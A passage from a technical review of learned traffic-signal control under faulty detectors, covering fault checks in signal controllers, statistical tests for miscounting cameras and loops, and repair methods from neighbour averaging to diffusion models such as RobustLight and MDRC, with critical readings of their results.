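| 16 junctions, heavy | 333.0 | 304.2 | 310.4 | 312.9 | 313.1 | 314.3 |

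The controller beat fixed-time control throughout, though at nine busy junctions its advantage shrank from 11% to 2%. The simulation has no yellow light between phases, so a learned controller that switches often loses none of the green time it would lose on the street. The 2% advantage might disappear if the simulation included yellow lights.

Memory helped, but it was not enough by itself. When Hu and colleagues replaced the memory layer with an ordinary one, waiting times rose and varied more, especially in heavy traffic. Every learned competitor also had memory, and several still did badly. One took 384.0 seconds on the busy 16-junction network with readings missing from 30% of lanes, 15% longer than fixed-time control. Others failed to learn when more readings were missing.

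Some competing methods did worse with few missing lanes than with many. One averaged 249.5 seconds with 10% missing and 193.7 seconds with 40%, in moderate traffic at the nine junctions. The 10% result varied hugely between runs, so it may be partly luck, but there is also a plausible reason for the difference. If a lane is empty half the time, dead detectors account for about 18% of zero readings at the 10% rate and 57% at the 40% rate. A policy trained at the lower rate can treat zero as empty and usually be right, with bad results for the few lanes where it is wrong.

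A label for each reading would remove that ambiguity if the controller could tell which detectors were out. Van der Vleuten gave CoLight a label showing whether each count was observed or estimated. Adding a measure of each estimate's uncertainty cut average travel time from 515 to 490 seconds, compared with 402 seconds for the simple combination of max-pressure and fixed-time control.

### Detailed maps or simple counts

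Rodrigues and Azevedo's policy based its choices on eight numbers: four queue lengths and four elapsed times. Su and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Traffic Signal Control with StageLight*, used 4,200, dividing 14 lanes into 7.5-metre cells and recording occupancy, speed and accumulated delay in each.

A short list of numbers is much easier to check. A technician can stand at the junction and compare each number with the road, and an engineer can run the policy through a large share of the possible combinations and look for odd choices. Almost any type of detector can supply the list. The detailed map needs a camera-like view of each lane for 750 metres, which trucks would often block. But the map separates situations that a count merges, such as five cars standing at the line and five still approaching at speed.

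Some evidence suggests that controllers with coarse states cope worse when traffic changes suddenly. Su and Yang trained three controllers on 1,000 vehicles an hour at one simulated junction and tested them on 2,000. Compared with training on the heavier flow, delay was 20% higher for FRAP++, which averages readings across lanes within 75 metres of the stop line. It was 3% higher for MPLight, which uses pressures over 150 metres, and 1% higher for their own controller, which uses the detailed map. Rodrigues and Azevedo had a similar problem with their eight-number state. When an incident blocked part of a road, the worst runs of a policy trained on ordinary mornings took almost three times as long.

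Neither result isolates the effect of the state representation. Rodrigues and Azevedo had no detailed version to compare, and MPLight transferred almost as well as the detailed map despite its coarse inputs. Unlike the other two, Su and Yang's controller also starts from a good timing plan for the hour, and its learned part can shift each green by only three seconds at a time and never more than nine from the plan. When the researchers set readings from parts of the detection area to zero in congested traffic, its delay rose by at most 2%, compared with up to 171% for MPLight and 169% for FRAP++. The limit on changes probably explains much of this steadiness, because a bad reading can alter the signal only slightly.

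One compromise is to give the controller a short list of numbers from separate devices. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the noise-trained policy that combined queue estimates with loop speeds scored −2.80 at the highest noise level, against −3.47 with queues alone. The loop speeds were exact in that test, which makes the result look better than it would with noisy loops. The principle is still sound, because snow on a camera lens spoils all 4,200 cells at once but doesn't affect a loop's reading.

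### Weaknesses that more training won't remove

The simulated faults only loosely resemble real ones. Most of these experiments set failed readings to zero, and none included a stuck-on detector. Müller and Sabatelli trained with false-detection rates of at most 6%, but in snow most of the Rantoul cameras' stop-line calls were false. A policy with memory can learn to smooth out random noise that changes at every reading, but not the errors caused by fog that hides cars on one approach all morning.

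Real faults also come in groups. Hu and colleagues partly reproduced this by blanking every lane of one approach together, and their controller kept shorter queues than its two strongest competitors. A better fault model for a particular site would start from that site's own error records. The simulator would first draw the weather, then give every camera the error rates measured in that weather and slow the traffic to match. Broken loops would stay broken for whole runs, reading either zero or constantly on, depending on the unit in the cabinet. The share of runs without faults would roughly match the share of hours in which the site's detectors work, which should limit the loss of performance on days without faults.

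A policy trained for every fault has to trade off performance on some faults against performance on others. When Al Rafi and colleagues compared remedies for bad readings, domain randomization typically left a larger performance gap than estimating the true reading first.

Training cannot supply information that never reaches the controller. Suppose a left-turn lane with its own phase has a dead detector, and nothing else at the junction or its neighbours shows whether cars are waiting. If eight cars arrive in half the cycles and none in the rest, the policy must either give the lane 16 seconds of green in every cycle, which is wasted in half of them, or give it less and leave drivers behind. The best it can learn for that lane is a good fixed-time plan, which will be wrong once demand differs from the simulator's.

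## Noticing a faulty detector while the signal is running

A policy can adjust for a dead detector only if its inputs show that the detector is dead. Signal controllers already run a few simple checks for dead detectors, and software can also run statistical tests on the detector data. Both methods work fairly well when a detector fails completely, but poorly when a camera still operates and misses some of the cars.

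### Checks inside the controller

AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *NTCIP 1202 Version 04* (2025), a draft of the American standard for exchanging data with signal controllers, defines three checks for faulty detectors. An engineer sets a limit for each check on each detector, and a limit of zero turns that check off.

| Check | The controller marks a detector as failed when | Range of the limit | Fault it suits |
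|---|---|---|---|
| No activity | No call arrives for longer than the limit | 1–65,535 minutes | Stuck-at-zero |
| Maximum presence | One call lasts longer than the limit | 1–255 minutes | Stuck-on |
| Erratic counts | Calls per minute exceed the limit | 1–255 | Rapid false calls |

The standard also covers alarms from the detector's own electronics, such as a broken loop wire, a short circuit or too large a change in inductance. These alarms don't depend on traffic, so they can arrive well before the other checks react. They don't help if the electronics unit loses power. The Federal Highway Administration notes that units with relay outputs then send a constant call, while units with solid-state outputs send none.

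An alarm clears when the condition that caused it ends. A loop with a loose splice can set off the no-activity alarm and then clear it with the next call, so technicians need a log of past alarms as well as a list of current ones.

When a check flags a detector, the controller puts a substitute call on that detector's phase. The engineer sets the form of the call with a number from 0 to 255. At settings from 1 to 254, the controller calls for green throughout the yellow and red, then holds the call for that many seconds of green. A setting of 255 produces a constant call, and 0 produces no call, which could strand drivers if the lane has no other detector. Every controller that follows the standard must offer at least the constant call. VS-PLUS, a signal-control program, also lets the engineer name another detector as a replacement.

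A substitute call is enough for an actuated controller, but a learned policy usually needs a count. Unless the software also passes on the alarm, the policy goes on using the failed detector's reading. The standard also puts fault codes in the same field as occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector. Values from 0 to 200 give occupancy in steps of half a percent, while values from 210 upwards are fault codes, with 211 meaning no activity. Software that treats 211 as a measurement will calculate an occupancy of 105.5% and show the policy a jammed lane, when the detector has registered nothing for hours.

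### Choosing the limits

If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that none arrives in t hours is e^(−λt). At 60 vehicles an hour, the chance of ten minutes without a detection is about 0.005%, so a gap that long almost certainly means a fault. At 6 an hour the chance is about 37%, and flagging the detector as faulty after ten minutes without a detection would produce about two false alarms an hour.

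Gaps longer than t occur λe^(−λt) times an hour on average. Setting this rate to one per 1,000 hours gives a limit of t = ln(1000λ)/λ.

| Vehicles an hour | Chance of no vehicle in ten minutes | Limit for one false alarm in 1,000 hours | Vehicles expected in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Practically zero | 1.3 minutes | 13 |
| 60 | 0.005% | 11 minutes | 11 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 30 minutes | 10 |
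| 6 | 37% | 87 minutes | 9 |
| 1 | 85% | 6.9 hours | 7 |

No single limit in minutes suits both rush hour and night. The draft standard lets each timing pattern use its own set of detector settings, so the night pattern could have a longer limit. The expected number of vehicles in the last column hardly changes, which suggests a simpler rule. Software that stores the usual traffic for each hour could add up the vehicles expected since the last call and raise an alarm when the total reaches about ten.

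Real traffic is less regular than this model. If an upstream signal releases the 60 vehicles in groups of five, only 12 groups arrive each hour, and the chance of ten silent minutes rises from 0.005% to about 14%. A safer limit is based on the longest silences recorded over several weeks when the detector was known to work. Even one false alarm per detector every 1,000 hours would produce 64 false alarms an hour in a state with 4,000 signals and 16 detectors at each.

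The maximum-presence limit has the opposite problem and fails on busy lanes. NTCIP Unleashed's *A couple more thoughts about detection diagnostics* (2012), a practitioner's blog post, describes a left-turn lane where a five-minute limit caused trouble because traffic never left a gap over the 60-foot loop. Cars that leave a queue two seconds apart at 20 mph have only about 44 feet between them, so such a loop stays occupied until the queue clears. The substitute call lasted ten seconds into the green, far too short for a busy lane, so the check would have cut the green when the queue was longest.

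The limit on how long a call can last before the detector is treated as faulty must be long enough to allow for parked vehicles. According to the Federal Highway Administration, most loop units hold a call for a stationary vehicle for up to ten minutes before they adjust to it and drop the call. A limit above ten minutes avoids mistaking most parked vehicles for faults, but it also leaves a stuck-on call in place for longer.

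A lane can release about one car every two seconds, so a limit a little above 30 counts a minute detects the erratic counts of a chattering loop. It would not detect a camera disrupted by snow, since even the worst system in Rantoul's daytime snow placed only about five calls per lane per minute.

### Testing whether the data make sense

A detector's count and occupancy have to agree. Suppose the combined length of a car and a loop is 24 feet and cars pass at 30 mph. Each car occupies the loop for about 0.55 seconds, so ten cars in a minute give an occupancy of about 9%. If the detector reports ten cars and an occupancy of 1%, each car would have had to cross in 0.06 seconds, at over 270 mph.

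Kwon (2020), in *Improve Traffic Volume Estimates from MnDOT's Regional Traffic Management Center*, turned checks of this kind into 13 daily measures for the approximately 7,830 detectors on the Twin Cities' freeways. The measures include long runs of zero counts, occupancy that stays locked on, values that never change, and a zero count with non-zero occupancy. The software then rates each detector as healthy, tolerable, impaired or nonfunctional.

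Kwon also compared the measures with logs of incidents and repairs. Roadworks lengthened the runs of zero counts, so a closed lane can look like a failed detector. After a repair, detectors often sent impossible negative counts for a few days before the data returned to normal. An alarm system therefore needs data on lane closures, and it should not treat a detector as working just because a crew has visited it.

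Freeway detector tests need changes at a junction, because a car waiting at the stop line during red normally produces full occupancy and no new counts. Checking for this pattern is more useful on upstream loops, or during green after the queue has started to move.

Comparisons over time and between lanes catch other faults. If a lane usually carries 200 vehicles between 8 and 9 a.m., with a standard deviation of 20, a count of 140 is three standard deviations low. The cause could be a fault or a school holiday. Comparing the lane with its neighbour helps tell them apart, because a holiday reduces traffic in both lanes. This does not work if one camera covers both lanes and misses cars in each.

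The signal's own record can also reveal a faulty detector. When an actuated phase keeps running to its maximum green in light traffic, a stuck-on detector is the likely reason, as the National Academies explain. Utah's open-source signal software includes this and similar rules in its automatic "watchdog" alerts. A learned policy that sets its own green times needs a different rule, such as an alarm when a lane's reported queue stays the same after several greens.

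According to the National Academies, Minnesota has replaced summary reports with real-time alarms, and Georgia has replaced monthly field checks with continuous monitoring. Agencies publish little about how many signal detectors these systems flag on a given day, and Georgia's 95% figure is a target, not a measurement. Controllers can also log detector faults as they occur, but the National Academies' review found no follow-up research that used these records.

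### Splashover and split pulses

A loop that detects cars in the next lane, or splits one vehicle into two pulses, can pass all the tests above. One published test rejected only counts above 3,100 vehicles per lane per hour, so a loop that reports 1,500 instead of 1,000 would pass. *Diagnosing Chronic Errors in Freeway Loop Detectors from Existing Field Hardware* (Coifman and Lee, 2011) presents algorithms, developed for Caltrans, for diagnosing both faults from the start and end times of every pulse.

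When a car in lane 2 sets off the loop in lane 1, it is usually near the edge of that loop's range, so the false pulse in lane 1 tends to start later and end earlier than the true one in lane 2. The algorithm counts the pulses in one lane that fall entirely inside a pulse in the next. Two cars driving side by side can produce the same pattern, so it subtracts the number expected by chance. For example, if lane 2 carries 1,000 vehicles an hour with 0.4-second pulses and lane 1 has 0.3-second pulses, about 3% of lane 1's pulses will fall inside one of lane 2's by chance. The method can therefore find only persistent splashover, typically affecting more than 2% or 3% of vehicles.

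The other algorithm finds split pulses by looking for two pulses with a very short gap between them. It compares the lengths of the pulses and the gap with each other and with the current traffic to rule out one car closely following another.

Coifman and Lee checked the algorithms against video from 15 freeway stations in Columbus, Ohio. For each of 78,785 pulses, a program displayed the video frame and a person recorded what had caused the pulse. At the worst station, 164 vehicles used lane 1 in ten minutes, but cars in lane 2 caused another 273 separate pulses on the lane 1 loop, so it would have counted 437 vehicles. Including false pulses that merged with real ones, the lane had 318 splashover events. The algorithm flagged 240 of them and produced no false positives in that lane.

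They judged that both algorithms performed well, but a junction is harder because cars waiting side by side start together when the light turns green, which produces many more coincidences than free-flowing traffic does. The algorithms are likely to work best on upstream loops at quiet times.

The video check also could not reveal a vehicle that produced no pulse, because it started from the pulses. At a few stations, Coifman and Lee used a separate trigger from the video and found that the loops rarely missed a vehicle completely. Cameras miss vehicles much more often than loops do.

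### When a camera loses contrast

Some cameras check the quality of their own picture, for example by measuring how much brightness varies across a patch of road that should contain strong edges, such as white lane markings on dark asphalt. If the variation stays below a threshold, the software treats the picture as unusable and places a constant call in every zone. Autoscope and Iteris did this in the Rantoul fog.

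Fog reduces contrast more at greater distances. At distance d and visibility V, about e^(−3d/V) of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 200 metres, a stop line 40 metres from the camera keeps 55% of its contrast, while a zone 120 metres away keeps 17%. A contrast test on the near part of the picture can therefore pass when the software can no longer detect cars in the far part. Both systems still missed many vehicles upstream in dense fog. Testing contrast separately in each zone should reduce this problem.

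Partial obstructions are also hard to catch. Snow over half the lens leaves plenty of contrast in the other half. At night, an unlit road has little contrast even in clear air, so a contrast threshold that works by day could cause constant calls all night.

A constant call protects drivers at an actuated signal, but it can have the opposite effect under a learned policy. If the software counts new calls, the policy's input shows an almost empty lane, and if it uses occupancy, the input shows a full one. An engineer should find out which happens at the site and pass the low-contrast warning to the policy as a separate input.

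### A camera that misses 30% of cars

Suppose rain makes a camera miss 30% of the cars in a lane that carries 100 an hour. The camera still reports about 70 an hour, so it passes tests for long silences, endless calls and erratic counts. It may also pass a test for low image contrast.

If cars arrive at random at 100 an hour and the camera misses each one independently with a probability of 30%, the detected cars form a random stream of 70 an hour. A road that really carries 70 cars an hour produces the same pattern, so no test on that detector's counts alone can tell the two apart. Comparison with other days shows that the count is low but not why, since rain that hides cars from the camera may also keep some drivers at home.

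The best evidence of a faulty detector comes from a different type of sensor. If a loop registers 90 vehicles in an hour and the camera has a matching call for 63 of them, the camera is detecting about 70%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish 70% from 95%. This works because rain affects the camera but not the loop. Two cameras could miss the same vehicles, so comparing them might not reveal the fault.

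With only one type of sensor, the software can compare counts from successive detectors, since cars don't vanish between them. Suppose a road between an upstream zone and the stop line can hold 40 cars, and 600 cars an hour pass through it. If the stop-line zone misses 30% of them, recorded arrivals exceed recorded departures by 180 an hour. After about 13 minutes the difference is more than the road can hold, so one of the counts must be wrong. With a 5% miss rate, this takes 80 minutes. Kwon applied the same principle between freeway stations, including the entrance and exit ramps. On a city street, driveways and parked cars can make the counts differ even when the detectors work. If rain affects both zones equally, the totals still agree and the check misses the fault.

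Weather and light readings change how likely it is that a camera is failing, though they can't prove it. Suppose a camera misses 30% of cars in half of all rainy hours but in only 1% of dry ones, while traffic falls by that much in 5% of hours. If the count drops by 30%, the chance that the camera caused the drop is about 17% in dry weather and 91% in rain. The calculation needs the site's own error rates for each kind of weather.

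A neural-network detector's average confidence score may not fall when the detector starts missing vehicles, because the software reports scores only for the vehicles it keeps. Suppose that in rain 70 of 100 cars score 0.85 and the other 30 score 0.3, below a cut-off of 0.5. The average over all the cars is about 0.69, but the average over the reported cars is still 0.85. Logging the rejected detections would reveal many of the faint cars, though some of those detections will be reflections. A car that the network doesn't detect at all has no score, and a network can give high scores to its mistakes.

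## Replacing missing or doubtful readings

After a check flags a detector, the controller still has to choose a phase, and a policy trained on complete data needs a number for every lane. A repair step is a program between the detectors and the policy that takes the readings and a list of the doubtful ones, and outputs a complete vector in the usual format. The policy stays unchanged, so an agency can add a repair step to a controller it has already tested, and the same step can work with a max-pressure rule or a neural network.

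### Simple substitutes

The easiest substitute is the last good value, which works for a gap of a few seconds. If a lane receives 360 cars an hour, or one every ten seconds, a count three seconds old is wrong by about a third of a car on average during red. A value held for a whole cycle is useless. If a camera fails halfway through a red with six cars waiting, about 12 are waiting a minute later and none after the next green. The policy still receives six throughout, a constant reading like that from a stuck-on detector.

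The program can do better by moving the count forward in time:

new estimate = last count + arrival rate × time − cars released during green,

with a minimum of zero. In the example, the estimate after a minute of red is 12 cars, give or take about 2.4 (the square root of the six expected arrivals). A green long enough to empty the lane removes the error. At the peak, when some cars don't get through, the error carries over into the next cycle and grows.

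The historical average for that hour can replace a missing arrival rate. Averaging arrivals is better than averaging queues, because a queue that swings between zero and ten averages about five, and a longest-queue rule would never serve a lane whose estimate is fixed at five if another lane always had six or more. Any historical average is wrong on a day with a football match or a closed road, and it includes any consistent miscount from before the detector failed.

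Today's traffic in neighbouring lanes can help estimate a missing reading. If two lanes go straight on and the left one usually carries 80% as many cars as the right, a reading of ten on the right suggests eight on the left. This works poorly for a turning lane, whose traffic may have little to do with the lane beside it. Counts from the upstream junction help there. If that junction has just released 20 cars and 30% of drivers usually turn left, about six will join the left-turn lane, give or take two.

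### Junctions that never had detectors

Some junctions have no past readings to average. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, simulated three road networks in CityFlow and removed every reading from up to a quarter of the junctions. To fill in the counts at such a junction, their program averaged the counts at the n neighbouring junctions one step earlier:

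ŝ(t) = (1/n) · Σ s(t − 1).

The formula takes no account of how many of the neighbours' cars are heading towards the junction.

The table gives average travel time in seconds with a quarter of the junctions unobserved. In every row except the first, the observed junctions ran learned policies on true counts.

| Control at the unobserved junctions | Hangzhou (16 junctions) | Synthetic (16) | New York (48) |
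|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time here and everywhere else | 609 | 714 | 1,100 |
| Fixed-time | 396 | 574 | 1,013 |
| Max-pressure on filled-in counts | 383 | 720 | 1,219 |
| Policy trained at observed junctions, run on filled-in counts | 332 | 661 | 415 |
| One shared policy, trained on true and filled-in data | 331 | 540 | 317 |
| Separate policies, trained only on filled-in data | 653 | 877 | 1,332 |

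The fourth row shows the repair step alone, with an existing policy running on estimated counts. It did very well in Hangzhou and New York. In the synthetic network, it was slower than leaving the unobserved junctions on fixed-time control. With three of the 16 junctions unobserved instead of four, it took 808 seconds, which was worse than using fixed-time control at every junction. Max-pressure control on filled-in counts also did worse than fixed-time control in two networks.

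Part of the gain in the fourth and fifth rows may come from using one policy for all junctions rather than from repair. The controllers in the second, third and sixth rows use a policy trained separately for each observed junction, which usually works less well in large networks. Mei and colleagues did not test a shared policy with fixed-time control at the unobserved junctions, so the two effects can't be separated.

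In the last row, the policies at the unobserved junctions learned from estimated counts and from rewards that a neural network had estimated from those counts. With no true data to correct them, they did worse than fixed-time control in all three networks.

Performance also fell when two unobserved junctions were next to each other, because each then lacked a neighbour's readings to average. A separate test used five junctions in Atlanta with different layouts, one of them unobserved. A shared policy cut average travel time there from 986 to 838 seconds.

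### Learned prediction and denoising autoencoders

A neural network can learn how readings are related and use this to estimate missing ones. During training, the program takes complete records and hides some readings at random, and the network estimates them from the rest. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimates and the hidden values. The inputs can include earlier readings, readings from neighbouring junctions and the current signal phase.

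More complex estimates are not always better. When Mei and colleagues replaced the neighbour average with a neural network designed for traffic forecasting, travel times improved with few junctions unobserved. But performance fell faster as the number of unobserved junctions grew, because a network that has learned to rely on many inputs is affected more when they are missing.

Minimizing the squared error also pushes the estimate towards an average. Suppose a lane with a missing reading is equally likely to hold no cars or 12, depending on whether a group from upstream has arrived. The estimate with the smallest squared error is six, which never occurs. If another lane has eight cars, a longest-queue rule will always choose that lane, although half the time the first lane has 12.

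A denoising autoencoder handles readings that are doubtful rather than missing. During training, the program takes a correct vector x and spoils it with noise or zeros to make x̃. One part of the network compresses x̃ into a shorter list of numbers, and a second part expands the list back to full length. Training minimizes

‖decode(encode(x̃)) − x‖².

The short list can't hold every detail, so the network has to keep the patterns that lanes share and drop what looks like noise. It only learns to undo the kinds of error used in training. If those were small random errors, it won't have learned to correct for a camera that reports nine cars in an empty lane all night.

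### Compressed sensing in FuzzyLight

Li and colleagues ran FuzzyLight at 22 junctions. Its repair step deals with errors that arise between the detector and the controller. It uses compressed sensing, which recovers a list of numbers that are mostly zero from a small set of noisy measurements.

The software divides each lane into slots the length of a car plus a safety gap, and writes 1 for a slot with a waiting car and 0 for an empty one. This gives a table X with a row for each lane. The detector's computer multiplies X by a random matrix A that the controller also knows, and sends the result. Noise η on the way means that the controller receives y = AX + η. It then looks for the table with the smallest total of absolute values that still agrees with what it received:

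minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖y − Ax‖₂ ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest error it allows for noise. Afterwards it sets negative entries to zero and rounds the rest to whole cars.

With strong random noise on one simulated network in Jinan, average travel time under FuzzyLight rose by 4%, from 254 to 264 seconds. It rose by 14% under max-pressure control and by 26% under the learned controller CoLight, neither of which had a repair step. At five times that noise, FuzzyLight's average was 329 seconds, still below the 428 seconds of fixed-time control.

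Compressed sensing can't restore a car that the camera missed, because the car's slot already holds a zero before transmission and the controller recovers that zero. The method also relies on most slots being empty, which is least true at peak traffic, when cars fill the slots near the stop line in every lane.

In a street trial, Li and colleagues compared three months of FuzzyLight with a month of timings set by experts. At peak hours, throughput rose by 36% in one city and 24% in the other, and stops fell by 46% and 38%. A signal can't raise the number of cars that arrive, so unless the old timings left long queues unserved, throughput gains this large may partly reflect different traffic in the months compared. The city authorities allowed a comparison only with the existing timings, so the trial doesn't show how much the repair step contributed.

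### How diffusion repair works

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also generate lane counts that look like real traffic and are consistent with the readings from the detectors that still work.

Training begins with a correct vector x₀ and adds random noise ε in many small steps. After t steps,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last vector is almost pure noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from x_t. Repair runs the process backwards. At each step, the program uses the network's estimate ε̂ to guess the clean vector, then adds most of the noise back:

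x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε̂.

For one lane, with cars divided by 20 as before, if a_t = 0.64, x_t = 0.70 and the network estimates the noise at 0.5, the guess is (0.70 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.5, or ten cars. With a_{t−1} = 0.81, the next value is about 0.67. The program continues past the first guess because a guess made from mostly noise is little better than an average. As the noise shrinks, each guess can take more account of the other lanes.

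Some readings are good and should stay as they are. A mask m marks each one, with 1 for trusted and 0 for flagged. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The program fills the flagged entries with random noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in the whole vector, using recent traffic states and the last phase as well.
3. The program updates the flagged entries with the formula above.
4. It takes the real readings, adds the amount of noise that belongs to this step, and puts them back in the trusted entries.
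5. It adds a little noise to the whole vector and repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times, so that the filled-in values settle into agreement with the real ones.
6. It moves to the next, less noisy step, and continues until no noise is left.

Step 4 is the one that uses the mask:

x_{t−1} = m ⊙ x_known + (1 − m) ⊙ x_filled,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With four lanes, readings of 5 and 8 in the first and third, and failed detectors in the others, m is (1, 0, 1, 0). The 5 and the 8 come out essentially unchanged.

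For noisy readings, the program treats the detector vector itself as a partly noisy x_t and cleans all of it without a mask, so it can also change readings that were correct.

### Three diffusion repairs

In *RobustLight*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model that repairs readings before they reach an existing controller and trains while the system runs. They report that it improved recovery by up to 50.43% compared with no repair. *DiffLight* (2024) uses one diffusion model both to fill the gaps and to choose the phase, so an agency would have to replace its policy to use it. But DiffLight avoids the problem in the last row of Mei and colleagues' table, because its training doesn't treat filled-in rewards as real ones.

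*MDRC* is a faster successor to RobustLight. It skips many of the steps on the way back from noise, and one model serves several cities. Training uses a method called Reptile, a simpler relative of the meta-learning method MAML. The program trains a copy of the model briefly on each city i, which gives weights φᵢ, then moves the shared weights θ towards the average of the copies:

θ ← θ + (μ/N) · Σ(φᵢ − θ),

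where N is the number of cities and μ the step size. The result should need little data to adapt to a new city.

In the main test of failed detectors, each simulated junction had one detector for each of its four approaches. The researchers disabled either the west detector or both the west and east detectors. The table gives average travel time in seconds for an improved max-pressure controller.

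| Traffic | Fixed-time | West lost: no repair | RobustLight | MDRC | West and east lost: no repair | RobustLight | MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 352 | 297 | 315 | 1,060 | 610 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 323 | 273 | 279 | 1,210 | 756 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 341 | 282 | 281 | 1,110 | 571 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 530 | 370 | 318 | 1,187 | 564 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 410 | 351 | 341 | 783 | 447 | 350 |

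Repair helped in every row, often by a large margin, but it did not restore normal performance. In the FuzzyLight tests, which used the same traffic, this controller took 254 seconds on Jinan 1 with all detectors working.

The paper's main result is that MDRC lowered average travel time by 12.75% under structured sensor loss, compared with RobustLight rather than an unrepaired controller. The figure is the fall in the sum of 20 travel times, ten from the table and ten from a learned controller, so the slowest cases count most. MDRC's total was about 1% higher than RobustLight's with one detector lost and 20% lower with two lost, so the whole gain comes from the two-detector case.

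In that severe case, the repaired controller was slower than fixed-time control in six of 15 cases, which covered the three controllers tested with MDRC on five sets of traffic. On Jinan 2, it took about two and a half times as long. With one detector lost, it beat fixed-time control in all 15 cases.

Moving the model to a new city gave mixed results. On eight junctions in Cologne, random noise raised a learned controller's average travel time from 54.4 to 67.5 seconds. MDRC cut this to 62.5 seconds without local data and 62.2 after adapting to 50 local samples, recovering about 40% of the loss. When the model was moved between Jinan and Hangzhou and detectors were missing, adapting it to 100 local samples made travel times worse in five of ten cases. In one New York test, the unadapted model did worse than RobustLight, perhaps because the controller there passes information between junctions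 and so spreads bad estimates. Under random noise and deliberate attacks on the readings, average travel time was 6.77% lower with MDRC.

### What happens when the flags are wrong

MDRC needs another method, such as the checks described in the previous section, to flag the fault first. In most of its tests, the program had exact information about which detectors had failed. In one further test, half the readings were missing and only 60% or 80% of them were flagged. The rest reached the controller as zeros.

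| Traffic and model | No repair | 60% of faults caught | 80% caught | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1, model trained on this city | 704 | 485 | 386 | 428 |
| Hangzhou 1, model from Jinan | 667 | 602 | 547 | 496 |
| Hangzhou 1, adapted to local data | 667 | 585 | 536 | 496 |

Repairing the faulty readings always gave better results than using them unrepaired, but only one of the six results beat fixed-time control. The fixed-time travel times in this comparison come from the paper's other tests. Catching more faults helped more than adapting the repair model to the city, so an agency might gain more from better detector checks than from a better repair model.

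The test did not include false alarms, in which the program discards a correct reading and replaces it with an estimate. These may matter a good deal, because many checks flag a reading that is unusual for the hour, and a repair model trained on ordinary days tends to return an ordinary value. If a closed road sends three times the normal traffic into one lane, the check could reject the correct count and the repair model could replace it with the usual one.

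### Real detector data and a real cabinet

*MDRC* also uses a morning-peak record from one street junction, with readings every second for 3,600 seconds from 12 detector channels, one per movement. The researchers hid half the channels, and the model estimated them from the other half, the four previous states and the last phase. The estimates were much closer to the hidden measurements than the incomplete input was, and adapting the model to local data reduced the error further. The paper shows these results in a chart but does not give the error as a number of cars.

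The researchers didn't compare the diffusion model with a historical average or the last good value, either here or in simulation. The results show that the model can estimate missing channels on real data, but not that it does so better than these simpler methods. The evaluation also treats the detectors' measurements as correct, so any cars the detectors missed are also missing from the reference data.

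For the hardware test, the researchers connected four roadside radars to a small computer at the junction. The computer turned the detections into lane counts and sent them by fibre to a server with one graphics processor. MDRC was to run on the server, ahead of an unchanged FuzzyLight. The server sent the phase recommendation back to the small computer, which checked it against the signal's timing limits before passing it to a commercial controller.

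The system ran for 9.16 hours, or 32,389 cycles of about one second each. A decision was available in 99.79% of cycles (all but 69), and every recommendation stayed within the signal plan. The run tested the path from detector to controller, while the researchers timed the repair separately, at about 28 ms on a server of the same type. Adding about 10 ms for the rest of the path gives the reported 38 ms per one-second cycle.

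The processing time may be longer when detectors have failed. In the paper's simulated tests, filling in missing channels took 73 to 86 ms because the program repeats steps to fit the filled-in values to the real ones. This leaves plenty of time in a one-second cycle. RobustLight took 612 to 1,095 ms for the same task, which is too slow for a decision every second but fast enough for one every ten seconds.

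MDRC's gains come only from simulation, since nobody measured travel times on the street with it. FuzzyLight, RobustLight and MDRC share a first author, Mingyuan Li, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Plausible but invented readings

The main danger of a good repair model is that its mistakes look like real data. Suppose a left-turn lane's detector has failed and a road closure has sent 15 cars into the lane, while the lanes around it are quiet. The model, trained on ordinary mornings, fills in two cars during red and none after green, as a working detector would report on a quiet day. The policy then gives the lane a short green, or none if other lanes have longer queues.

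A policy with memory can learn to distrust a zero reading that lasts too long. Replacing the zero removes that clue and can also hide the fault from any check that runs on the repaired data. The software should therefore run its health checks on the raw readings and store those readings, with their flags, beside the repaired ones.

Estimates can also reinforce themselves. MDRC bases each estimate partly on recent states, and in deployment the recent states of a lane with a failed detector are earlier estimates. If the model estimates that the lane is empty, the controller skips its phase, and the next estimate again starts from an empty lane. This repeats until a limit on red time forces a green.

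The mathematical guarantee in the *MDRC* paper doesn't rule out any of this. It limits the distance between two distributions, p₀ for real traffic states and q₀ for repaired ones:

W₂(p₀, q₀) ≤ C₁√L + C₂Δt + C₃W₂(p_T, q_T).

L is the model's training error, Δt is the size of the steps, and the last term is the mismatch at the noisy starting point. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. A small distance means that repaired states, taken together, resemble real ones. Even a program that ignored the detectors and picked random states from the archive would have a distance of zero. For control, the estimate has to be close to the traffic at a particular junction at a particular moment, which only comparisons with hidden readings can test.

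### Should the repair step report its uncertainty?

MDRC passes the controller a single repaired vector, so the policy can't distinguish a measured count of six from an estimated one, even though the difference can change the right decision. Suppose two lanes both show six cars, but one count is measured and the other is an estimate for a lane that is equally likely to hold no cars or 12. A 12-second green releases up to six cars. It would serve six in the measured lane, but either none or six in the other, an average of three.

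A diffusion model can indicate how uncertain a repaired reading is, because different random starting noise gives different answers. The program can run the repair 20 times and measure the spread of the results. At 75 ms each, 20 runs in sequence would take 1.5 seconds, but a graphics processor can do many of them at once.

One way to use the spread is to give it to the policy as an extra input. The policy must then be retrained, which removes the main advantage of the repair step. The evidence for a benefit is also weak, since the gain in van der Vleuten's thesis was small.

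The alternative keeps the policy unchanged. The program runs the policy on each of the K repaired vectors ŝ_k and averages the scores for each phase a:

Q̄(a) = (1/K) · Σ Q(ŝ_k, a).

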